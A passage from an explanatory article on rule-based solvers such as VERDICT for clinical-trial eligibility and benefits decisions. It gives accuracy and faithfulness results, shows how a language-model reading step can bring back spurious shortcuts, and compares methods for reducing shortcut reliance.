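4. A second solver looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. If Nora could cook unaided, for example, she would no longer qualify.
5. A language model puts the result into words without being able to change it.

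The charity's phrase appears nowhere in the formula, so the solver cannot use it.

The researchers tested how well VERDICT decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials, using synthetic patient records from two collections. They compared it with systems that let a language model decide and, in the second collection, also with another system that uses a solver. The table gives F1 scores, which here penalize both wrongly accepting patients and wrongly turning them away. All systems in the same row of the table used the same language model.

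| Collection and language model | VERDICT | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| SIGIR 2016, GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SIGIR 2016, GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| SIGIR 2016, GPT-4o-mini | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| TREC 2021, GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| TREC 2021, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| TREC 2021, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The advantage is small with GPT-4.1, and the labels treated as correct are imperfect. A panel of GPT-5 judges labelled the first collection, and the official labels for the second were made for a search task. The results at least suggest that deciding by rule need not reduce accuracy.

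The other systems did much worse on the self-faithfulness test. When the researchers edited a rejected patient's record to remove the stated reasons for rejection, the systems changed their decision in only 27% to 65% of cases. A clinician judged about 80% of a sample of the edits to be valid, so bad edits may explain some of the failures. In one case, a system turned down a ten-year-old boy with signs of sleep apnoea because the trial did not specifically invite children. VERDICT accepted him, which matched the reference label, and listed what staff should confirm when they saw him, such as his medication.

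Systems that left the decision to a language model also had trouble following instructions about missing information. With the policies in the prompt, they reached the required decision 65% to 68% of the time. Even when a program had already applied the right policy to each condition, they did so only 71% to 81% of the time.

### Where the reading can bring a shortcut back

VERDICT's guarantees apply to the formula and the list of facts, both of which a language model writes. Suppose the model has learned to accept claims more readily in letters that open with the charity's phrase. It might then record "needs help with cooking" for one of the charity's clients whose letter is vague about meals, but leave the condition unresolved for another applicant whose letter is equally vague. The solver would process both records correctly and print a flawless trace for each, but two applicants with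 the same needs could still get different decisions.

Linking each fact to a passage in the letter lets an official check whether the passage supports the fact. But the problem with "Iran" and "disappointed" remains on a smaller scale, since the model may cite a sentence about the kitchen for a value that was influenced by the opening phrase. The risk is greatest when information is missing. The researchers traced 31 of VERDICT's 59 disagreements with the official labels in the second collection to how it had filled in facts that the record did not mention, and 10 to misreading the criteria. These counts measure accuracy, so they would not reveal a shortcut that usually gives the right value.

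Splitting the decision makes the remaining problem easier to audit. The office can delete the phrase from a letter, run the reading step again, and compare the recorded facts one by one. If "needs help with cooking" changes from "yes" to "unresolved", the office has found the shortcut and the condition it affects, even if the final decision stays the same. The office would miss many such changes with a classifier that returns only "grant" or "refuse".

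### What each method costs and where it fits

The table compares the methods. The accuracy figures come from different tasks and baselines, so they are a better guide to whether a method lowers accuracy than to how much.

| Method | What it secures | Accuracy | What people supply | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Little response to small changes at marked positions in training | Restored on digits with a misleading patch | Marks on some examples | Shortcuts that sit in particular words or regions |
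| Four objectives in VISFIS | Nothing strictly, but predictions change less with irrelevant objects | Up 1 to 3 points on the usual tests | Marks on all training examples | Inputs that divide into objects |
| Simulated reading times | Nothing strictly | No loss reported | Nothing beyond labels | Classifying pairs of sentences |
| Select, then predict | Hidden words do not reach the predictor directly | 0% to 199% more errors | Optional rationales | Texts where a short passage settles the answer |
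| Predict, select, verify | The highlighted words would be enough for the same decision | No loss | Nothing beyond labels | Showing evidence for a decision |
| B-cos model | Contributions that add up exactly to the output | Down 1 to 4 points | Nothing beyond labels | Text classifiers such as BERT |
| Solver with written rules | The decision follows from the recorded facts | Slightly better than language models alone | Rules, and policies for missing facts | Decisions with explicit criteria |

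A gradient penalty suits a studio that wants reviews sorted by their prose, because the studio has no written rule for what makes a review favourable, but a program can find and mark nearly every rating. Deleting the ratings would be simpler still. The benefits office has a written rule and a duty to explain its decisions, so it has the most to gain from a solver. A website that removes toxic comments also has a rule, but it might say only that a comment must contain a threat or an insult to be removed. A solver would add almost nothing to a rule that short, because the hard part is deciding whether a remark is an insult, and the language model would still have to make that judgment.
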